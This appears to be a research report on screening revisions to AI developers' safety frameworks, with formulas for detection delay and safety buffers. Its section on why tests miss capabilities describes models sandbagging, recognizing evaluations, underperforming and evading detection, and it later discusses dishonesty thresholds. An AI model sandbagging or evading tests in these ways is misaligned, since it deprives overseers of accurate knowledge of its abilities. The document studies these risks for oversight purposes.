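The old sentence holds two commitments, one to test and one to publish. The first has changed in four ways: minor releases no longer trigger a test, the security team is no longer responsible for testing, "will" has become "aim to", and tests are no longer guaranteed to cover hacking or pathogen design. The second is as firm as before, because the present tense is as strong as "will", but the public now gets a summary instead of the results. The reviewer would record both commitments as weakened and list all five changes,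 so that each can go to the right screening question.

Zhu coded capability thresholds but left out sentences that merely define terms, which makes this part of the codebook too narrow for a screening test. A new definition can change a commitment even when the commitment's wording stays the same. For example, if a framework requires outside testing of every "frontier model" and a revision raises the amount of computing power that makes a model "frontier", fewer models will need outside testing. A reviewer should list each changed definition under every commitment that uses the term.

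Each entry should give the old and new wording, the label and the affected dimensions. The developer's reasons can go beside them. The NRC has a similar requirement in its rules on transporting radioactive material. A company that wants to reduce a commitment in its approved quality-assurance program must identify the change, the reason for it and the basis for concluding that the revised program still meets the requirements.

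### What developers' own accounts leave out

A developer could save reviewers this work by publishing a complete list of changes itself, but existing accounts of changes are far from complete. In September 2026, Zhu tested these accounts on the frameworks of twelve developers. Seven of the developers had published at least two labeled versions, and he traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

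That figure describes what happened to old commitments. It leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, so it does not establish that frameworks became weaker overall. It also counts mixed changes as weakened, and without them the share falls to 70%.

Zhu then read each developer's account of its revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether someone who had read nothing else would know that a commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog passes this test for the change in the table because it gives both the old and new rules. OpenAI's changelog fails it for the company's earlier promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". In version 2, only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the change.

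Many accounts fall between these two. Microsoft told readers that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. It had gone from discussing possible improvements every six months to discussing them at least every twelve months. A reader would know where to look but not that the interval had doubled. Such a partial mention counts as a failure to identify the change on Zhu's strict reading, but not on the lenient one.

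Eight of the twelve pairs had an account to check, and those eight contained 392 material changes, including additions. The accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The percentages exclude the other four pairs, which all belong to xAI, because xAI published no account of any revision.

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were thus about equally likely to omit either kind of change completely, but they tended to be vaguer about weakenings. Zhu does not infer a motive. Changelog writers may simply be more interested in the new measures they are introducing.

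The percentages also depend on how finely the reviewer splits the text. If a reviewer divides a section into three commitments, one partial mention of that section in the changelog can count as three failures. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The weakest part of the study is its coding. Zhu alone designed the rules, settled the disputes and wrote the paper. All the other coders were versions of Claude, and the policy of Claude's maker was among the texts. In a sample of 50 commitments, two Claude models that had not done the original coding agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement was 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether an account had announced a change, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the measure's originator sets as the minimum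 for even tentative conclusions.

Most of those disagreements concerned the line between announced and partially announced changes. The lenient figure fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure is therefore a rough estimate. It is unclear whether either rate is unusually high, since Zhu had no comparable figures for other regulated documents.

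These weaknesses matter less for a screening test than for the study's headline figures. The test needs a reliable list of material changes, and the coders agreed on that list. But the coders were language models following the same instructions, so they may have made the same mistakes, and their agreement is limited evidence that the list is reliable. Two people should separately list the changes in each revision, then compare lists before anyone starts on the screening questions.

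### Replaced files and marked-up texts

Even a careful reviewer can start from the wrong document, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were harmless, such as OpenAI's punctuation fixes and Google DeepMind's correction of a contributor's surname. The two material differences were both in Meta's version 1.1.

Meta originally applied that framework to models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A copy from late March 2025 omitted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that would only match those abilities. Meta had also changed the criterion for stopping a release from a model's contribution to a "catastrophic outcome" to its contribution to a "threat scenario". Both copies were called "version 1.1", so two people could have had different rules without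 any reason to suspect it.

Zhu saved every file and computed a hash for it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. This takes little effort. The baseline should consist of saved files with their hashes and dates, because the text at a web address or under a version number can change. A new hash shows only that the file is different, so someone still has to compare the contents.

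Marked-up texts, or redlines, show every deletion and insertion between two versions, making them the most complete kind of account that any developer publishes. Only Anthropic publishes them, and it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced the changes in the small revision that followed. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts identified only three of them on the strict reading.

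Even so, the redline did not show which edits mattered or whether they made the policy stricter. Six of its 15 marked passages were editorial, and Anthropic did not say whether two of the five material changes made the policy stricter or looser. The answer often depends on the rest of the document. For example, a policy might require a developer to compare each new model with "released models", and a redline might show "released" struck out, which adds internal models to the comparison. The developer may then catch more dangerous models if the comparison is meant to find them. But more models may skip testing if the policy exempts a new model when a similar one already exists.

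A redline also covers only the two texts that the developer chose to compare. It would not show a promise made at a product launch or the total change since an outside review, and after a complete rewrite it would mark almost every line. It is most useful for checking the reviewer's list. Every marked passage should match either an entry on the list or a note explaining why the edit is not material.

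## Screening for dangerous capabilities that go undetected

For each material change, the reviewer first asks whether it could let a model's dangerous capability go undetected, or go undetected for longer than under the baseline. This matters because a developer applies the required safeguards only after finding the capability.

This question divides into six smaller ones. The examples in the table come from the developer that tests its models on 40 simulated utility networks.

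| Sub-question | Edit that should raise a flag |
|---|---|
| Which models and dangers does the developer test? | Models that only employees use no longer need the hacking test |
| How often does it test? | Every six months instead of every three |
| What triggers an extra test? | "After each doubling of training compute" becomes "after major upgrades" |
| How hard do testers try to draw out the ability? | Specialists get two days with the model instead of two weeks |
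| What result counts? | The model must reach the warning level in three runs instead of one |
| Who else may test? | Outside specialists take part only if the company invites them |

A developer can change what a test result means by changing the burden of proof, even if the warning level stays the same. The question on safety buffers covers changes to the warning level. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. A model with ambiguous results would have received stronger protections by default under version 2.2, but not necessarily under version 3.0.

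The same revision narrowed the range of dangers the framework covers. Version 2.2 had a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Hacking was the only entry, and Anthropic promised to test for it before or after deployment. Version 3.0 has no such list, and its table of thresholds has no row for hacking. Anthropic can still run the tests, but a reviewer should flag that it no longer promises to.

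Changelogs often miss edits of this kind. Zhu found 65 material changes to how developers run their evaluations. Where the developer had published an account of the revision, that account failed to identify 72% of these changes on the strict reading.

### Estimating the delay before detection

A simple model shows how the frequency and quality of tests combine. Suppose a developer tests every T months, its AI crosses a threshold at a random moment between two tests, and each later test has the same chance p of catching this. The first test comes T/2 months after the crossing on average. It takes an average of 1/p tests to catch the capability, so the developer waits a further 1/p − 1 intervals after that first test. The expected time undetected is:

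T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Months between tests (T) | Chance that a test catches the capability (p) | Expected months undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 7.0 |

Doubling the interval between tests doubles the delay in detecting a dangerous capability. If the tests also get worse, the delay is more than three times the original, though each edit might look modest by itself.

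Anthropic moved to six-month intervals in 2024 because less frequent tests could be better ones. The formula also shows when better tests can make up for the longer wait. Tests every three months that catch half of all crossings leave a capability undetected for 4.5 months on average, the same as tests every six months that catch 80%. But even a perfect test every six months leaves an average delay of three months, so if the old quarterly tests caught more than two-thirds of crossings, no improvement could compensate for doubling the interval.

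These values of p are invented, and a reviewer will rarely know the real ones, so the formula is more useful for working out the direction of a change and how large an improvement is needed to cancel it out.

It also assumes that tests fail independently, so that a dangerous capability missed by one test is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. If p is 0.8, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. In practice, a developer that repeats the same tasks with the same methods will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose its tests always catch four-fifths of dangerous capabilities and never catch the rest. The average success rate is still 0.8, but repeating the tests will never reveal the remaining fifth. The developer will learn of those capabilities only by changing its methods or when someone uses them to cause harm.

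Partial blind spots also lengthen the delay in detection. If each quarterly test has a 95% chance of catching each of three-quarters of dangerous capabilities, but only a 35% chance of catching each of the rest, the average chance is still 80%. The expected delay nevertheless rises from 2.25 months to 3.0, because the hard cases take much longer to find.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a set of tests as a function from the level of danger tested for to the rate of detection, whereas the formula above uses a single p. The difference matters for screening because an edit may affect detection at some levels more than others. For instance, a developer that dropped its longest and hardest hacking tasks might still detect moderate ability as reliably as before but no longer be able to detect extreme ability. Neither model covers the harm from a missed capability,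 so a reviewer has to consider that separately.

### What makes tests miss

The most common cause of a missed capability is weak elicitation, which means testers do not get the model to do its best. In the earlier example, the same model broke into as few as 4 networks or as many as 17, depending on how hard testers tried, and a developer that stopped at 4 would have seen no cause for concern.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that help a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even so, it treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A model that passes today could therefore fail next year, even if the model itself hasn't changed, if outsiders have found better ways to use it.

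One edit to OpenAI's elicitation rules deserves a separate flag. In the Beta, OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning copies of the model with extra training in, say, hacking. In Version 2, the elicitation effort depends on the access OpenAI expects users to have, and fine-tuning is given as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Someone who stole the weights could also fine-tune them, so tests without fine-tuning could underestimate what the thief would gain.

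A second cause is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI made this a research category in 2025 and plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or else use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. If the example model broke into 8 networks but testers suspected it could have broken into 14, they would record 14 and the model would exceed the warning level.

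Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. The lowest tier already includes models that can recognize a test if prompted and "may subtly underperform when instructed". Models in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they describe what it is preparing for more than what it has measured. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep ruling out sabotage by its models, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

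The companies have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own tests, so these statements are good evidence that the problems are real. Neither company gives a failure rate, though, so it is hard to judge how large the problems are. The statements also suggest that tests are unlikely to fail independently. A model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next one of the same design, so running that test twice as often would help little. A reviewer should therefore flag an edit that weakens elicitation even if the same revision makes tests more frequent.

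### Four changed clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver have all revised clauses that bear on this question.

| Clause | Before | After | Could a capability go undetected for longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trigger for full testing | An increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of accumulated improvements | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Yes under the text; unclear in practice |
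| OpenAI's rule on derived models | Evaluations to catch any "non-trivial capability change" | Derived models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | Unclear: "safety measures" may or may not include tests |
| OpenAI's outside access | "We will also continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation if OpenAI deems it warranted, "when available and feasible" | Yes under the text; unclear in practice |
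| Naver's testing schedule | "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly", or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | "Ongoing safety evaluations" of services, with no set interval | Yes for loss of control, unless model tests continue elsewhere |

In each case, the new clause relies more on the developer's judgment of when to look closely. This is a particular weakness in a detection rule, because a developer cannot respond to a capability it has not noticed. An unclear answer should also count as a flag, as it does under the nuclear rule.

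### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment by comparing a model with the last one that had undergone full testing. The new model needed full testing if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had increased fourfold. It also needed full testing once six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

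Version 3.0 dropped both triggers. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and gives the evaluation results for each model. Zhu coded the change as a weakening that Anthropic had only partially announced, because the announcement gave the new schedule but didn't mention the lost trigger.

The old trigger's main advantage was that it required more frequent testing as AI progress accelerated. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates its research threshold with a hypothetical ninefold increase in effective scale per year, which would become 81-fold if the pace of progress doubled. At the slower rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month rule would have prompted a test first. At the faster rate, it takes 3.8 months. If tests catch 80% of crossings, the expected delay would be 2.8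 months under the old trigger and 4.5 months under a six-month schedule. The two schedules would therefore differ during rapid acceleration, when late detection could do the most damage.

That comparison treats the schedule for reports as the schedule for tests, but the two may differ. Anthropic also publishes system cards when it releases models, and it could test every model thoroughly even if its policy doesn't promise that. The new text is stricter in one respect, because it no longer exempts models below the fourfold mark from further testing.

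Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed, but that phrase has no numerical threshold. A model that Anthropic judged to be only slightly better would wait for the next regular report. Under version 3.4, a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the date described could wait about seven months. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so the deadline doesn't apply if its tests miss the danger.

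Someone doing a full evaluation could settle much of this by asking Anthropic when it tested recent models and what the tests covered. If Anthropic tests every model before release and at least as often as the old triggers required, it could write that into the policy with little added burden.

### OpenAI's footnote on derived models

Developers often make new models from existing ones by fine-tuning them, distilling them (training a smaller model to imitate the original), or quantizing them (storing the weights with less precision). In version 2, OpenAI added a footnote saying that a model made in these ways ordinarily needs no "additional safety measures" if the original had not crossed a High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that the new model's abilities have increased significantly. The Beta had no such exemption. In it, OpenAI promised to repeat its evaluations as often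 as needed to catch any nontrivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

Two things suggest that "safety measures" includes tests as well as safeguards. If the phrase means only safeguards, the footnote changes almost nothing, because a model below the High threshold does not need High safeguards anyway. The footnote also belongs to the section on which models OpenAI must test. Against this reading, the sentence the footnote is attached to says that the framework covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and OpenAI would need some way to notice those increases.

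The three techniques also carry different risks. Quantizing a model is unlikely to give it new abilities, but fine-tuning can. OpenAI itself said in the Beta that fine-tuning might better draw out a model's abilities in a particular area of risk. Suppose a model breaks into 9 of the 40 networks, one below the warning level, and the developer then fine-tunes it on records of real intrusions. The new version might break into 13, but on the broader reading of the footnote, nobody would have to run the test unless they already suspected a large improvement.

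OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could supply the grounds for suspicion. It provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model, but does not require them; OpenAI "may" conduct them "from time to time". The changelog for version 2 does not mention the footnote. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by stating that derived models still go through its standard automated tests, which are designed to be practical to run often.

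### OpenAI's promise of outside access

Outside testers are most valuable for finding what a developer's own tests consistently miss. Suppose internal tests never catch a certain kind of capability, and outsiders with different methods have a 50% chance of catching it every six months. Adding the outsiders reduces the expected delay before detection from indefinite to nine months. If they used the developer's own tests, they would miss the same capabilities and might add nothing.

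In the Beta, OpenAI promised outside access and independent audits of its evaluations. The auditors would either reproduce the findings or review the methods. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also seek independent opinions on the evidence.

OpenAI gives the results of its own evaluations as an example of a reason for deeper testing. This makes sense for confirming an alarming result, but it is a poor way to find what the evaluations overlook. If the internal tests miss a capability, their results will look reassuring, and OpenAI will have less reason to bring in the outside testers who might have found it.

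The old promise was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI did not specify how many outsiders would get access, for how long or before which releases, and its leadership had the final say on how to carry it out. OpenAI may also have continued to give outsiders access after the wording changed. A reviewer could check by listing who tested each major model before release under each version, and how long they had. Even if the practice had not changed, the edit would still need a flag, because OpenAI could now end the practice without revising its framework again. Whether outsiders can see the results of OpenAI's tests falls under a separate question, on who can check.

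### Naver's quarterly tests

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) set a goal of evaluating its most advanced systems every three months for the risk that humans could lose control of them. If performance rose sixfold, Naver would evaluate them sooner. The framework suggested computing power as an indicator of performance.

The quarterly goal would have prompted most tests. Under steady progress, the sixfold trigger would come first only if performance rose sixfold in less than three months, equivalent to a nearly 1,300-fold increase in a year. The trigger mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as a new model trained with far more computing power than the last. Yet Naver described quarterly testing only as a "goal", while it said systems "will be assessed" after a sixfold increase, so its firmer commitment applied to the rarer event.

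Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) moves the focus from models to the services built on them. Naver argues that its services now combine several models, and that the same model can be riskier in one service than in another. The framework requires an impact assessment before launch for high-impact services in sensitive areas. Naver continues to evaluate services after launch using feedback and experience, but the framework sets no fixed interval or performance trigger for doing so.

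These evaluations may catch problems the old ones would have missed, such as a danger that arises only when two models work together. But Naver describes them as checks on whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. A shopping assistant could pass such a check even if the model behind it had become able to evade human control. The new list of risks covers threats to life, economic loss and unjust discrimination, but no longer has a category for loss of control.

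Naver may still test its models separately. It says its AI Safety Center manages safety "from the model to the service", but not how often the center tests models or for what. Zhu counted this change as announced because Naver said in its press release that it was replacing the performance criterion. The change still needs a flag because the announcement does not make clear whether Naver still tests for loss of control.

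A reviewer should also check the baseline for later edits. Naver's copy of the older framework is dated 17 June 2024 but names the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver did not set up that center until March 2026, so someone has edited the file since it was first published. The reviewer should look for an earlier copy before relying on the rest of its wording.

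## Screening for thinner safety buffers

Finding a dangerous capability helps only if the developer still has time to respond, so the reviewer asks whether a change to the framework thins the safety buffer between the warning level and the danger level. Because models keep improving, the buffer lasts only a certain length of time, and faster progress in AI can shorten that time even if nobody edits the framework.

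### What a buffer has to cover

A buffer has to be large enough to cover the combined effect of the wait between tests, measurement error and the time needed to add safeguards. Suppose a model scores just below the warning level. The developer will learn nothing more until the next test, and its models will keep improving in the meantime. The testers may also have underestimated the model, in which case it is closer to the danger level than its score suggests. When a later test does show that a model has reached the warning level, engineers still need time to put safeguards in place.

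A developer that promises to pause training and withhold the model after an alarm can use a thinner safety buffer, because the model will not improve while engineers finish the engineering work. If a revision drops that promise, the reviewer should check whether the buffer is still large enough, even if its size has not changed.

### How developers have expressed buffers

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A model that narrowly missed the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test, leaving a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could continue during testing, and it also had to absorb any measurement error. It did not have to allow time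 to build safeguards, because Anthropic promised to pause training if they were not ready.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, left less room for error. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted "early warning evaluations" to flag a model before it came within the same sixfold or three-month distance of a "critical capability level", DeepMind's term for the danger level. The buffer was therefore equal to the testing interval, so a model that fell just short of triggering the warning could be almost at the danger level by the next test, unless DeepMind set the warning earlier than it had promised.

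DeepMind dropped these figures in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and introduced an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Version 3.1 (2026) describes these thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, but readers cannot tell whether that means a factor of 1.1 or 6. They also cannot compare the buffer with a fixed interval between assessments, because DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions if they have materially improved.

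Version 3.1 does add some earlier warnings. DeepMind now has "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that a model undermines human control. DeepMind has not set one for hacking.

A reviewer should flag a clause in the same version about models that reach an alert threshold. If DeepMind judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include updating that threshold. Anthropic's first policy had a similar provision, since an alarm can be false. But Anthropic had to confirm that the model was not close to the danger level and then revise the policy, with board approval, before it resumed training. DeepMind can change an alert threshold without revising its framework, so the baseline should include the thresholds in use.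 This could matter soon, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a website that tracks companies' policies.

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, including improvements in capability after an assessment, but lets the developer decide its size. Stelling and colleagues also recommend margins, arguing that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

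### How long a buffer lasts

If a capability doubles every d months, a buffer of factor B lasts

d × log₂(B) months,

where log₂(B) is the number of doublings needed to multiply the capability by B. A fourfold buffer is two doublings, so it lasts 14 months if capability doubles every seven months.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a fourfold buffer lasts about 7.2 months instead of roughly 14.

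Whether that is enough depends on what the buffer has to cover. In this example, the developer tests every six months and needs three months to put safeguards in place, and its tests may underestimate a model by a factor of 1.5. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model narrowly misses the warning level and keeps improving throughout.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
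|---|---|---|
| Length of a fourfold buffer | 14.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Wait until the next test | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Allowance for measurement error | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Time to put safeguards in place | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Time left over | 0.9 months | −3.9 months |

At the slower rate, the developer finishes its safeguards almost a month before the model becomes dangerous. At the faster rate, it finishes them nearly four months after, even though the framework's rules are the same.

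The developer could solve this by testing every two months, which would bring the total down to 7.1 months. It could also lower the warning level. If T is the interval between tests, S the time needed for safeguards and e the factor by which tests may underestimate a model, the buffer has to be at least

B = e × 2^((T + S)/d).

In the example, this comes to 3.7 at the slower rate and 8.5 at the faster one. Testing every six months would require a warning level below an eighth of the dangerous ability at the faster rate. Current models might already exceed that level, and if so, the developer would need the safeguards ready now.

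Progress alone can thin a buffer, so the reviewer has to ask this question on a schedule as well as at each revision. DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, but a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. It would be better to repeat the calculation after each round of tests, when the developer has new data on the rate of progress. DeepMind already says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes a buffer inadequate, and the screening test would make it routine to check whether that has happened.

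A buffer stated in months can be more durable than one stated as a factor. If a developer promises a warning at least nine months before danger, it has to lower the warning level as progress speeds up. But the developer must then forecast when its models will become dangerous. METR's example framework (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code, includes a section for such forecasts, headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

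### Why task length is only a stand-in

METR measured its doubling time mostly on software tasks, and dangerous capabilities may grow at other rates. A model that can work on code for twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to someone growing a pathogen, who also needs laboratory skills and materials. METR counts tasks that a model completes half the time. That success rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily try again, but too low for an attack that allows only one attempt.

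Dangerous capabilities can also improve in jumps. In the example of the 40 simulated utility networks, the buffer from 10 to 20 is a factor of two, which would last 3.6 months on METR's latest figure. But if the next ten networks all rely on the same kind of defense, a model that learns to defeat it could go from 10 to 20 in a single release. The doubling also cannot continue for long, because there are only 40 networks.

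The reviewer should therefore use the developer's own results in the relevant domain if there are enough of them. If there are too few, METR's figure is a reasonable substitute. It is also a useful check on a developer that reports much slower progress. If the two disagree, the shorter doubling time is the cautious choice.

### Moving a level or making it unmeasurable

A revision can affect the buffer at either end, and some edits that weaken protection make the buffer look larger.

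| Edit | Warning level | Danger level | Apparent buffer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | |
| Raise the warning level | 14 | 20 | 6 | The developer has less time to act |
| Raise the danger level | 10 | 30 | 20 | Required safeguards can wait until the model is well past the old danger level |
| Raise both | 20 | 30 | 10 | The warning comes only at the old danger level |
| Put the danger level into words | 10 | "Many" | Unknown | Nobody outside can calculate the buffer |

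To catch these edits, the reviewer should compare the new warning level with the old danger level and separately flag any rise in the danger level. The developer may have good evidence that the old danger level was too low, but that evidence should be assessed in the full evaluation.

Lowering the danger level can also thin the buffer. If new research suggests that a model becomes dangerous at 14 networks instead of 20, a developer that corrects the danger level but leaves the warning level at 10 has cut its buffer from 10 networks to 4. The correction is an improvement, and the flag should prompt the developer to lower the warning level too.

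If a revision removes the number from a level, the reviewer can no longer do any of these calculations and should flag the revision for that reason alone. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds and observed that developers repeatedly removed numbers from them. DeepMind and xAI are two of the examples.

### DeepMind's threshold for AI research

DeepMind's framework has a critical level for models that speed up AI development itself. The first version gave the example of a model that could improve "the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X". Version 2.0 set the threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The two figures measure slightly different things, but a reader could at least see that the example had become stricter.

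In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" and replaced the 2020–2024 rates with "historical rates". The wording is the same in version 3.1. Zhu coded the change as a weakening and noted that DeepMind had announced it as part of a revision that "sharpened" its capability levels.

Dropping this illustration is a material change, unlike most such deletions, because it was the only guide to how much acceleration counted as "substantial". Changing the reference period, which was not an example, is material in its own right. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady rate through 2024, rose to 1.5 times that rate in 2025 and reached twice that rate in 2026. The 2026 rate would match DeepMind's example under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 DeepMind could compare it with the 2025 rate and find an increase of only a third.

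DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model that could greatly accelerate research, but that nobody had yet used for this, could meet the old threshold but not the new one. DeepMind recommends stronger security for the weights of a model that meets the threshold. Since a model now meets it only after the acceleration has happened, its weights could have weaker protection for longer.

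DeepMind has a reasonable argument for relying on observed progress. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should show what its models can do. In version 3.0 it also allowed itself to base the alert threshold for this risk on such experience instead of test scores. That may be better evidence than an artificial test, but outsiders cannot see it. In a full evaluation, reviewers could ask DeepMind what rate of progress would trigger the alert, and how many months before the critical level it expects the alert to come.

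### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set a dishonesty rate of less than 50% on the MASK benchmark as a condition for releasing a model. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In xAI's view, a tendency to deceive could make a loss of human control more likely.

The company planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, but xAI (2026) instead removed this threshold in the June 2026 version. It now applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", and promises "appropriate safety margins", but the passage specifies neither a limit nor the size of a margin.

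The old limit was weak because a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases could pass, and xAI had no warning level below the limit. Adding a margin would have been an improvement if xAI had kept the numerical limit. With a limit of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, for instance, a model with a dishonesty rate of 45% would fail. Under the new wording, nobody outside the company can predict whether a model at 45% or even 60% would pass.

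xAI may have become stricter in practice. It says it considers evidence from expert testers as well as benchmark scores, and it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A model could thus fail for reasons that the old limit would have missed. But the change still needs a flag, because xAI could also accept a model that the old limit would have stopped.

### Can a number be falsely precise?

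A developer might defend such edits by arguing that nobody knows enough to justify a precise number. This argument has some merit, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer and its threshold for AI research. Benchmark scores such as the dishonesty rate on MASK can also mislead because a model may recognize the test, a problem that xAI itself raised in 2025.

The defense is strongest when the developer explains why a number does not measure what it was supposed to, as Anthropic did. But uncertainty about a buffer is a reason to make it larger, and removing the number does not make the tests more accurate. The developer still has to decide at what point to act. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating risk tolerances, the maximum risks that developers will accept, makes any later weakening visible, and publishing a warning level does the same.

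The defense doesn't fit the DeepMind and xAI edits well. DeepMind had already avoided false precision by writing "e.g." before the number. xAI's limit of 1 in 2 was crude, but xAI could have kept it as a minimum requirement and used its broader judgment to reject more models.

A developer that distrusts a single figure can publish a range and act on the cautious end of it. For example, if experts think a model becomes dangerous between 16 and 24 networks, the developer can measure its buffer from 16. It can then revise the range as the evidence improves, and everyone can see which way the range moved.

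## Screening for reduced safeguards

An early warning helps only if the developer then protects the model well enough. For each material change, the reviewer asks whether, once a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer could now store, use or release it with less protection than under the baseline.

Changelogs are a poor guide to reduced safeguards. Zhu found 69 material changes to protective measures around deployed models. Developers had published an account of the revision for only 34 of these changes, and on the strict reading, those accounts did not identify 71% of the 34.

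### Five things to compare

A safeguard clause can become weaker in at least five ways. The examples come from the developer that tests its models on simulated utility networks.

| What to compare | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The measure demanded | The filter stops 99 of 100 attack requests | The filter stops 95 |
| The threats and people it must withstand | Storage protects the weights from outside thieves and employees | Storage protects them from outside thieves |
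| When it must be in place | Before release | Within three months of release |
| The proof that it is adequate | Outside specialists try for two weeks to beat the filter and fail | The security team reports that the filter works |
| The exceptions | None | Approved customers get the model without the filter |

Only the first edit changes the number most readers would look for, but the others can matter more. Suppose attackers send 1,000 requests a month, and the model's refusals stop 80% of them when there is no filter. With a 99% filter from the first day, 120 requests succeed in a year. If the filter arrives three months late, 690 succeed, nearly six times as many, although the developer still promises a 99% filter.

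### Edits that do not count as reductions

Many edits to safeguard clauses are harmless, and a test that flagged them all would waste reviewers' time. eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* lists such edits for nuclear quality-assurance programs. Licensees do not reduce a commitment by correcting spelling or punctuation, or by making administrative improvements and clarifications. The regulation also names six other kinds of edit, which the proposed test adapts.

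| Harmless in a nuclear program | Harmless in an AI framework |
|---|---|
| Adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved | Adopting a newer edition of an outside security standard, if it keeps every protection the framework relied on |
| Using an alternative that the NRC has approved, if its reasons apply to this plant | Using a safeguard that outside reviewers have accepted for the same threat and a comparable model |
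| Replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the function clear | The same |
| Replacing specific organization charts with generic charts or text | The same, if readers can still see who is responsible for what |
| Deleting text that repeats guides or standards the licensee is committed to | Deleting text that repeats another document, if that document is public, equally binding and subject to the same screening |
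| Reorganizing, if quality staff keep their authority and their independence from cost and schedule | The same for safety and security staff |

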